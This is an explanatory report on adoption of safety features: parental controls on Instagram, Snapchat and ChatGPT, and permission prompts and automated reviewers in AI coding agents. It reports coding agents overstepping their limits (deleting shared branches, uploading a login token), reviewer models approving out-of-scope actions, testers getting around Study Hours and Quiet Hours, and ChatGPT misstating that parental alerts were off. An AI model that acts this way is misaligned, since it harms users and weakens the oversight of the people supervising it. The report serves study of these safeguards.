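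Account recovery remains a worry, as it was with the second factor. A third of the organisations in the 2026 survey named lost devices and restoring accounts as a barrier, although 89% were confident they could restore an employee's access. Staff resistance was a smaller problem. Among organisations that had difficulty getting employees to change their habits, 53% called this a minor factor, 33% saw or expected active resistance, and 8% had delayed their rollout because of it.

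After an owner adds a passkey, a thief who has the account's password can still log in if the account accepts it without a second factor. In that case, the owner gets a quicker login but little extra protection, except against typing the password into a fake page. The share of accounts with a passkey therefore overstates the share that are safe from stolen passwords. To get the full benefit, a service has to remove the password or require a second factor with it. Dashlane, which would gain from wider use of passkeys, wants more companies to set a date for making them mandatory. LY Corporation is one of the few that have done so, giving Yahoo Japan's users until spring 2027.

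## Parental controls, from social media to ChatGPT

Few parents set up the supervision tools that social media apps offer. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on, and in early 2024 fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat did. By contrast, Meta, which owns Instagram, says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the protective settings it now turns on for them. ChatGPT also turns on some protections for teenagers automatically, but others require a parent to link accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not appear to have published how many parents have linked accounts.

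### Supervision that few families set up

On most platforms, a parent has to link their own account to their child's before they can supervise it. They can then see some of what the child does, such as whom they talk to, and on some apps they can set limits. *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, a Washington Post article quoted by Social Media Today, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that by the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had turned supervision on, and fewer than 10% of the parents involved had changed any of their child's settings. So fewer than one teen in a hundred had a parent who had changed a setting, although some parents may have learned something useful just by looking at their child's activity.

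Two other companies gave the US Senate specific numbers in early 2024. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024), Snapchat's owner, Snap, said that about 400,000 teens had linked their accounts to a parent's, out of about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17. That is 0.7%, and the share of all teens with an account was probably lower, because many don't use the app every day. Discord, a chat service, had 15,500 linked children's accounts, according to NBC News's *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. It had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone, so the share was at most 0.6%. Discord had launched its tool less than a year earlier, but Snapchat's had been available since August 2022.

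Snapchat's tool works only if both the parent and the teen opt in, as Michigan Public (2022) reported at its launch, so either can prevent supervision by doing nothing. But even if nine in ten teens had refused, a usage rate of 0.7% would mean only about 7% of parents had sent an invitation. Most of the families not using the tool were therefore probably ones where the parents never sent an invitation.

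Parents report using other kinds of controls much more. In a survey covered by Fortune (2025), 38% said they used them on smart TVs and 35% on game consoles. Parents may overstate their use, but device controls also take less effort, because one setting can cover many apps and usually doesn't need the child's agreement. Parents who reported more screen time for their children were less likely to have installed controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or stricter parents may both install controls and limit screen time, in which case the controls mostly protect the children who need them least.

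Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm And More* reported in May 2026 that the number of American teens enrolled in supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. Even if 10% had been enrolled before, doubling that would leave 80% without supervision. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 that he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

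### Break reminders before and after the default changed

Mosseri was testifying in a trial in which four American states accused Meta of misleading the public about addictive features. The evidence included internal documents with adoption figures for two opt-in tools. Take a Break, launched in 2021, prompts users to stop after they have scrolled for a while, and its adoption was 1.8%. Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silences notifications at night, and its adoption was 8.7%.

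George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, said his team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned on Take a Break and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. The higher figure of 1.8% may come from a different period, and it presumably also includes teens who turned the reminder on but ignored it.

Mosseri had published a more flattering figure in 2021, when he reported that more than 90% of the teens who set the reminders kept them on. The figure was accurate and similar to the 95% of Facebook users who kept two-factor authentication after accepting a prompt, but it covered only teens who had already chosen the feature.

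Volichenko's team wanted the reminder on by default for younger teens. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics are how long and how often people use Meta's products. Inertia can explain why teens left the reminder off, but it was off to begin with because of Meta's commercial interest. Meta earns less when teens put their phones down, whereas a carmaker loses little when a driver keeps a lane warning on. Meta's lawyer replied that even a tiny share of Instagram's teens is hundreds of thousands of people, and that the reminder would not suit everyone. Someone who opens the app often but briefly would never see it.

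In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts and began enrolling all teenagers automatically. These accounts are private by default and restrict who can message the teen. They also mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am and prompt the teen to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teens had stayed in a default content setting introduced in October 2025.

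| Feature | How it starts | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram supervision, end of 2022 | Opt-in | Under 10% of teens |
| Snapchat supervision, early 2024 | Opt-in for parent and teen | 0.7% of daily users aged 13–17 |
| Discord supervision, early 2024 | Opt-in | At most 0.6% of users under 18 |
| Instagram's Take a Break, early figures | Opt-in | 1.8% |
| Instagram's Quiet Mode, early figures | Opt-in | 8.7% |
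| Instagram's Teen Account restrictions, 2025 | On from the start; under-16s need permission to leave | 97% of users aged 13–15 |
| Instagram's 13+ content setting, June 2026 | On from the start; teens need permission to loosen it | About 90% of teens |

The Teen Account settings are on by default, and parents can change them, but a 14-year-old whose parent says no has to keep them. The 97% therefore includes teens who are happy with the settings, teens who never asked to change them and teens whose parents refused. It leaves out those who gave an adult's birthday when they signed up. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who keep the settings would be better evidence of inertia, since teens that age can change the settings without permission unless a parent supervises the account.

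On 26 August 2026, during the trial, Meta (2026) announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general, including those of the four states, subject to a court's approval. Teens would get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that they could lift only with a parent's permission, and a default block on most features from midnight to 6 am. Prompts would also appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use. A teen who scrolled for two hours would see at least seven before reaching the limit, which could well cause alert fatigue. Meta argued that teens who face restrictions on one app move to another, and made part of its roughly $18 billion payment depend on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures.

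### Whether Instagram's settings work

A safety feature may give no protection because nobody has turned it on or because it doesn't work. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, an audit of child safety tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, checked for both problems. It examined whether each tool worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Turning a tool on by default can help when the tool works but users never find it in the settings menu, but it won't fix a tool that is broken.

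In Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 Instagram safety tools. They set up accounts for fictional teens, supervising parents and people trying to reach the teens, and acted out a scenario for each tool. They judged 30 of the tools (64%) ineffective or no longer available. Nine (19%) reduced harm but had notable limits, and eight (17%) worked as advertised. The failures included tools for filtering sensitive content and for managing time.

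The 64% figure doesn't measure how much of Instagram's protection fails, because the researchers counted features from Meta's list of safety announcements. A minor feature that Meta has dropped counts as much as the filter on every teen's feed. The researchers listed Take a Break as discontinued, while Mosseri testified that Teen Accounts turn it on by default. Both could be right if the 60-minute reminder replaced it. Fairplay campaigns for stricter regulation, and Béjar was a witness for the states against Meta. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* quotes Meta's reply that the report "repeatedly misrepresents" its efforts.

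Meta commissioned its own test from Alice, a company that stress-tests online safety systems. Alice found that teens in the default content setting saw 68% less mature content than on a leading competitor, and that they could not choose a looser setting without a parent's permission. It also found gaps, which Meta says it has fixed. For example, Meta's rules restricted videos of "subway surfing" but not of car surfing. Meta chose the tester, and the test used Meta's own guidelines to define mature content. Doing better than one competitor also doesn't show that the filter works well. The results don't directly contradict Fairplay's, because Béjar and his colleagues finished testing before Meta introduced the new content setting.

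Parental supervision may not change how teens behave, even when it works as designed. According to The American Bazaar, a survey of 1,000 teens and their parents for Project MYST, a Meta study, found no association between parental supervision and how attentive teens were to their own social media use. The finding is only correlational, and it could hide a real benefit if parents supervise more when they see a problem.

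A tool that is on in 97% of accounts has to work only about one time in fifty to match a perfect tool that is on in 1.8%. But parents who trust a tool that works so rarely may pay less attention themselves, and then it could do more harm than good.

### What ChatGPT does with and without a parent

OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of the company's announcement, describes the parental controls that ChatGPT has had since September 2025. Either the parent or the teen can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT limits graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay for the teen. Only the parent can lift these limits. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT won't work, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teen's chats out of model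 training.

Alerts about possible self-harm are on unless the parent opts out. When the system detects a possible danger, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. The teen can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent then gets a notification.

In January 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would also start predicting users' ages. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of their account, when and how they use it, what they talk about and what age they gave. If it estimates that they are, ChatGPT applies content protections automatically, as OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) explains. Adults mistaken for teens can leave the teen version by verifying their age.

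ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. It includes reminders to take breaks and to use Study mode, which offers hints and questions instead of answers.

| Protection | Who has to act | Whether the teen can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive content | Nobody, once ChatGPT treats the account as a teen's | Not through the settings |
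| Break and homework reminders | Nobody, once ChatGPT treats the account as a teen's | Yes, by ignoring them |
| Alerts to a parent | Parent and teen, by linking accounts | Yes, by unlinking, but the parent is told |
| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT won't work | A linked parent or the teen, by setting the hours | Not within the app, if a parent set them |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode | A linked parent or the teen, by setting the hours | Yes, in any chat |

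A teen whose parent hasn't linked accounts still gets the content limits and the reminders, but nobody gets an alert if the teen is in danger. The reach of the alerts therefore depends on how many accounts are linked, which Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed among the things OpenAI had not disclosed. If linking were as rare as on Snapchat, even perfect alerts would cover fewer than one teen in a hundred, and at Instagram's 2022 rate, fewer than one in ten. Controls on Snapchat's own chatbot, My AI, have the same weakness, because parents can decide whether their children may use it only through the supervision tool that so few families had set up.

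### Alerts that did not arrive

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half before the launch of the teen version and half after. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the results and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The testers acknowledge that the before-and-after comparison is weaker because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media's AI safety institute, which did the testing, takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial independence (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

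To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

Alerts did arrive in longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and the parent account received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts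 depend on a build-up of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is.

OpenAI objected that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). The company checks the parent's identity first, which can take several hours. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) asked what would happen if OpenAI connected a teen to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

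The strength of that answer depends on how many accounts were fully linked. If there were six, getting no alerts would be good evidence only against an alert rate above about 40%, because at that rate all six would fail to trigger an alert about one time in twenty. The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for longer than the new ones, so slow linking could produce the same pattern as a reliance on history. A better test would link new accounts, wait a day and then start the conversations. In either case, a parent who has just sent an invitation may assume that the alerts are already working when they aren't.

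OpenAI said in 2025 that it would rather alert a parent needlessly than stay silent. If Common Sense Media is right about account history, the system instead misses real crises while it waits for more evidence.

ChatGPT also did not always offer a crisis resource when a prompt called for one. Across 201 such prompts, the share of replies offering a hotline, a professional or another medical resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, while the share encouraging the teen to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed that under-18s were seeing hotline resources more often. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that did not need them, and teens who keep seeing needless referrals may stop reading them.

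### Leaving Study Hours and signing up as an adult

During Study Hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" at the start of the teen's messages. The testers found that they could delete it once per chat and go back to ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every homework assignment they gave it. They could also often get the answer in Study mode. On the account of a 13-year-old with Study Hours on, 43% of replies to homework requests included the option "Show me the answer". When Study mode was off, ChatGPT showed a reminder suggesting it in 91% of 80 runs, but completed the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it did so about 80% of the time.

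OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately lets teens leave Study mode, and that it had consulted education experts and teens and chosen a flexible tool over a hard parental lock. The tests show that a teen can leave, but not how many do. Testers looking for a way around a feature will use it whenever they find one, while many teens may stay with the default. However, a teen with homework due in 15 minutes has a strong reason to leave. Parents who think Study Hours is a lock are relying on protection that OpenAI did not intend to provide.

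Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT completely, are stricter, but the testers could get around them by changing the time zone on the device.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction by registering several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and using them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and needing a lift from their parents, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated their age but never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI replied that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately uses several signals instead of a stated age. It said users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version.

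The test therefore ended too early to show that age prediction fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult can go at least a week without the teen version. OpenAI has a reason for caution, because an adult mistaken for a teenager has to prove their age to leave the teen version. But a parent who sees ChatGPT reply as if to a 13-year-old could easily assume that the teen protections are on.

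### How many parents know there is something to control

Parents won't link accounts if they don't know that their child uses a chatbot. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teens and their parents in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent of the teens said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teen did, 18% said their teen did not, and about three in ten were unsure.

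Even if every parent who said yes was right, their children make up at most 51/64, or about 80%, of the teens who use chatbots. So at least one teen user in five has a parent who doesn't know they use one. Parental alerts are unlikely to reach these parents unless the teen starts the account linking.

But about half of all parents did know. If parents link to ChatGPT as rarely as they do to Snapchat, this kind of ignorance can explain only a small part of the low rate. Many parents who know about the chatbot may still not know that it has parental controls. Pew did not ask about this, and OpenAI introduced the controls during the two weeks of the survey, so few parents could have known about them. Others may not have thought much about the subject, since roughly four in ten said they had never talked to their teen about chatbots. Parents do have views about the riskier uses, though. Only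 18% were comfortable with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

### Restrictions that someone else sets

A driver who puts up with a beeping lane system also gets its protection, and can turn it off. A parent sets up parental controls, but the teen lives with the restrictions. The teen may therefore look for a way around a control that the parent is pleased with, and often has the device in hand to do it. OpenAI's linking rules partly account for this, because the parent finds out if the teen unlinks the accounts. But the parent may never notice a changed time zone or an adult's birthday on the teen's account.

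Teens also have a claim to privacy, and some families may reasonably decide not to use parental controls. Snap told senators that it had designed its tools to give parents some insight while respecting teens' privacy and autonomy, and that its research had stressed the differences between families. Snap also has a commercial interest in making this argument, because it wants teenagers to like its app. The 5Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns for children's rights online and has no such interest, welcomed Instagram's stricter privacy settings for minors but warned that the focus on parental surveillance risked limiting children's privacy.

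Alerts about a crisis are easier to justify than routine monitoring, but they can still go to the wrong person. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. An alert to her linked parent could make her less safe. Common Sense Media wants alerts to include the time and more details of the conversation, which would help most parents act but also reveal more of what the teen wrote in confidence. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent needs to keep the teen safe.

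Teens also need to know about the alerts to decide what to confide. In one test on a linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact their parents, although the alerts were on.

Automatic content limits protect teens even if their parents do nothing, and they don't show parents the teens' conversations. But they still affect privacy, because ChatGPT decides who needs them by analysing what its users, including adults, talk about and at what times.

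## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for permission before running a command, and they approved 97% of the requests. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, people approved a clearly dangerous command about six times in seven. The prompts were on by default, and most sessions started with at least some checks on, but this couldn't ensure that people read the prompts. Anthropic has since changed the default so that a second model checks most commands in place of the user and blocks the ones it judges dangerous.

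### What the agent asks and how users can answer

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools on a programmer's computer. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits code and runs commands, using the results to decide what to do next. Commands are the riskiest part because they can do almost anything the programmer can, including deleting files and publishing private code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from its own log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic says the agent was overeager, trying to help but going further than the user intended.

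Permission prompts give the user a chance to catch such mistakes. Users who find them too slow have four alternatives.

| Choice | What the user does | What can stop a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Answers every prompt | The user, by reading and understanding the prompt |
| Allow-rules | Approves a type of command in advance | Nothing, if the command matches a rule |
| Skip all checks | Turns the prompts off | Almost nothing |
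| Sandbox | Sets which files and networks the agent can reach | The operating system, if the command reaches outside |
| Automated reviewer | Describes the task and any limits | A second model |

An allow-rule can be narrow, such as always letting the agent run one particular test. It can also cover every command that starts a Python program, which is practically the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. A sandbox, an isolated workspace for the agent, works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs, and tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

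For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex, in May and June 2026. They found that the agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that offered little transparency or control.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% and added figures on how users avoided the prompts altogether.

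| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompts for single actions that users rejected | 3% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Command-line users who had written an allow-rule for commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with checks off | 25% |

Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the automated reviewer in Codex approves 99.1% of requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

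Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they don't agree to whatever the agent proposes. Plans are in ordinary language, come up much less often than commands, and deal with something programmers have opinions about.

However, rejecting a plan usually means asking for a better one, so the 39% mostly reflects disagreement about how to do the work and doesn't show that people catch dangers in plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a poor approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. A plan also doesn't list every command that will follow, so a user can review it carefully and still miss the one that does damage.

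Allow-rules weaken the prompts less visibly than turning them off does. Among the command-line users, Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had a broad one. If they are shares of only the users with rules, about half of those users had a broad one, or roughly a quarter of all users. Someone with a broad rule still sees an occasional prompt, and their session still counts as having its checks on.

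Some Codex users have the same habit as Claude Code users. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file even let the agent start, without asking permission, another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain harmful commands that even a careful user can't detect from the prompt. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so we can't tell from them how risky each habit is.

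### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

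The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the reviewer alone (89.0%) and 800 more than the person alone.

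People were also a worse backup for the reviewer than their average block rate suggests. They blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Commands that the reviewer misses apparently tend to look harmless to people too.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the reviewer's rate did not change. This looks like alert fatigue, but testers who approve everything quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group could have included more careless people. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because people missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Some may have already been in the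 habit of clicking yes in their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so losing a folder wouldn't have hurt them, and they knew less about the project than a developer who had spent months on it. Developers may do better on their own projects. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, and real users can face hundreds of prompts in a session. The true rate for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

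A reviewer has to let safe commands through as well as catch dangerous ones, since one that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands. The experiment did not measure false alarms, but Anthropic had measured them in March for an earlier version of the reviewer, which works in two stages. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower second check of the actions flagged by the first reduced this to 0.4%.

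The second check also raised the share of dangers missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though 52 cases are too few for the 17% to be precise. Alarms that give fewer false warnings usually miss more real dangers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

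Together with the usage data, the experiment allows a rough estimate of how much protection the prompts gave. If checks were off in 25% of sessions and users caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the rest, the prompts would have stopped

0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 10%

of all dangerous commands, and fewer once we count those that allow-rules let through. An automated reviewer that catches 89% would do as well if it ran in only one session in nine.

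### What other studies found about attention

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with developers, but a smaller experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

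Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, about actions that anyone can judge, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. For instance, 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have welcomed.

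In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. These participants blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing prompts might still help programmers who face hundreds.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. This fits a preference for control, but they didn't scrutinise the requests much. When the assistant asked about an action that overstepped, they approved it two times out of three. Overall, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action individually. Yan assigned some of this group after the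 initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 22.4% of survey respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

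Caring about quality in general doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check permission prompts carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review is an established part of a programmer's job, whereas checking commands is a newer task that interrupts their work.

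Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more, and the gap remained. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more without close review. All these findings rely on self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

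Users who approve actions without reading them may still be supervising the agent in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had probably stopped checking each step and were watching for signs of trouble instead, which can work if they notice a problem before it does damage.

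### How the reviewer performs outside the experiment

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer.

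This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose the reviewer may have been more skilled or have given the agent different work. The percentages also depend on the share of sessions that the safety systems flag, which Anthropic did not publish. Suppose they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 reviewed sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven reviewed sessions would then contain serious harm, and the reviewer's advantage would disappear.

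An outside test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were often vague. One asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When an agent tried to delete or change something outside the intended limits, the automated reviewer approved it in 54% of cases for Claude Code, 80% for Qwen Code and 93% for Codex.

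In 132 of these 143 cases, the limit that the action broke did not appear in the request or in anything else the agent had seen. Yang and colleagues therefore submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence specifying what the agent was allowed to touch.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
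|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence made the reviewers stricter and less obstructive. It also improved the agents, none of which tried to exceed their limits in 384 new runs with those limits stated. The Claude Code figures are rough because they cover only 24 out-of-scope actions and the reviewer's decisions varied. The reviewer approved 13 of the 24 the first time, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them.

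These results are consistent with the 89%. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the actions in this test were wrong only because of something the user had left unsaid. Codex's results also depended heavily on the choice of cases. Its reviewer denied 90.3% of the invented cases of overstepping in OpenAI's evaluation but only 7% of the actions that broke a limit in the outside test, though the two tests used different models as the reviewer.

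Users usually know whose files they meant, but a reviewer can't work that out from a vague request. Users can still contribute this information, and writing it down at the start takes much less attention than checking every prompt for it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the reviewer treats a stated limit, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But in a long session the software may drop the message containing the limit, so the company recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

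### The reviewer becomes the default

Anthropic calls its reviewer auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as an opt-in preview on 24 March. All users could turn it on from 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Recent versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that handle American health data under a special configuration still start with manual prompts.

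In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without the reviewer's approval. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code ignores broad ones because they would let the riskiest commands run without review. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent is told why and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

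The new default applied automatically to people who had never changed the setting. Those who had chosen another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Users whose settings turn off all checks have the most to gain from the reviewer, but they get it only if they agree to it. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of them have agreed.

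Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and the company says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also commissioned the experiment that supports the switch, and did not list the dangerous commands when it announced the results, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, a slightly favourable choice of commands could hardly explain a gap of 800 to 6.

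Anthropic's employees apparently trust the reviewer with their own work. When the programmer Simon Willison asked staff how they ran Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone there used auto mode. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it conceded that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment doesn't contradict that advice, because it compared the reviewer with people who mostly did not check carefully.

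Codex relies more on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that by default the agent has no network access, can usually change only the current project, and asks for permission when it needs to go further. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

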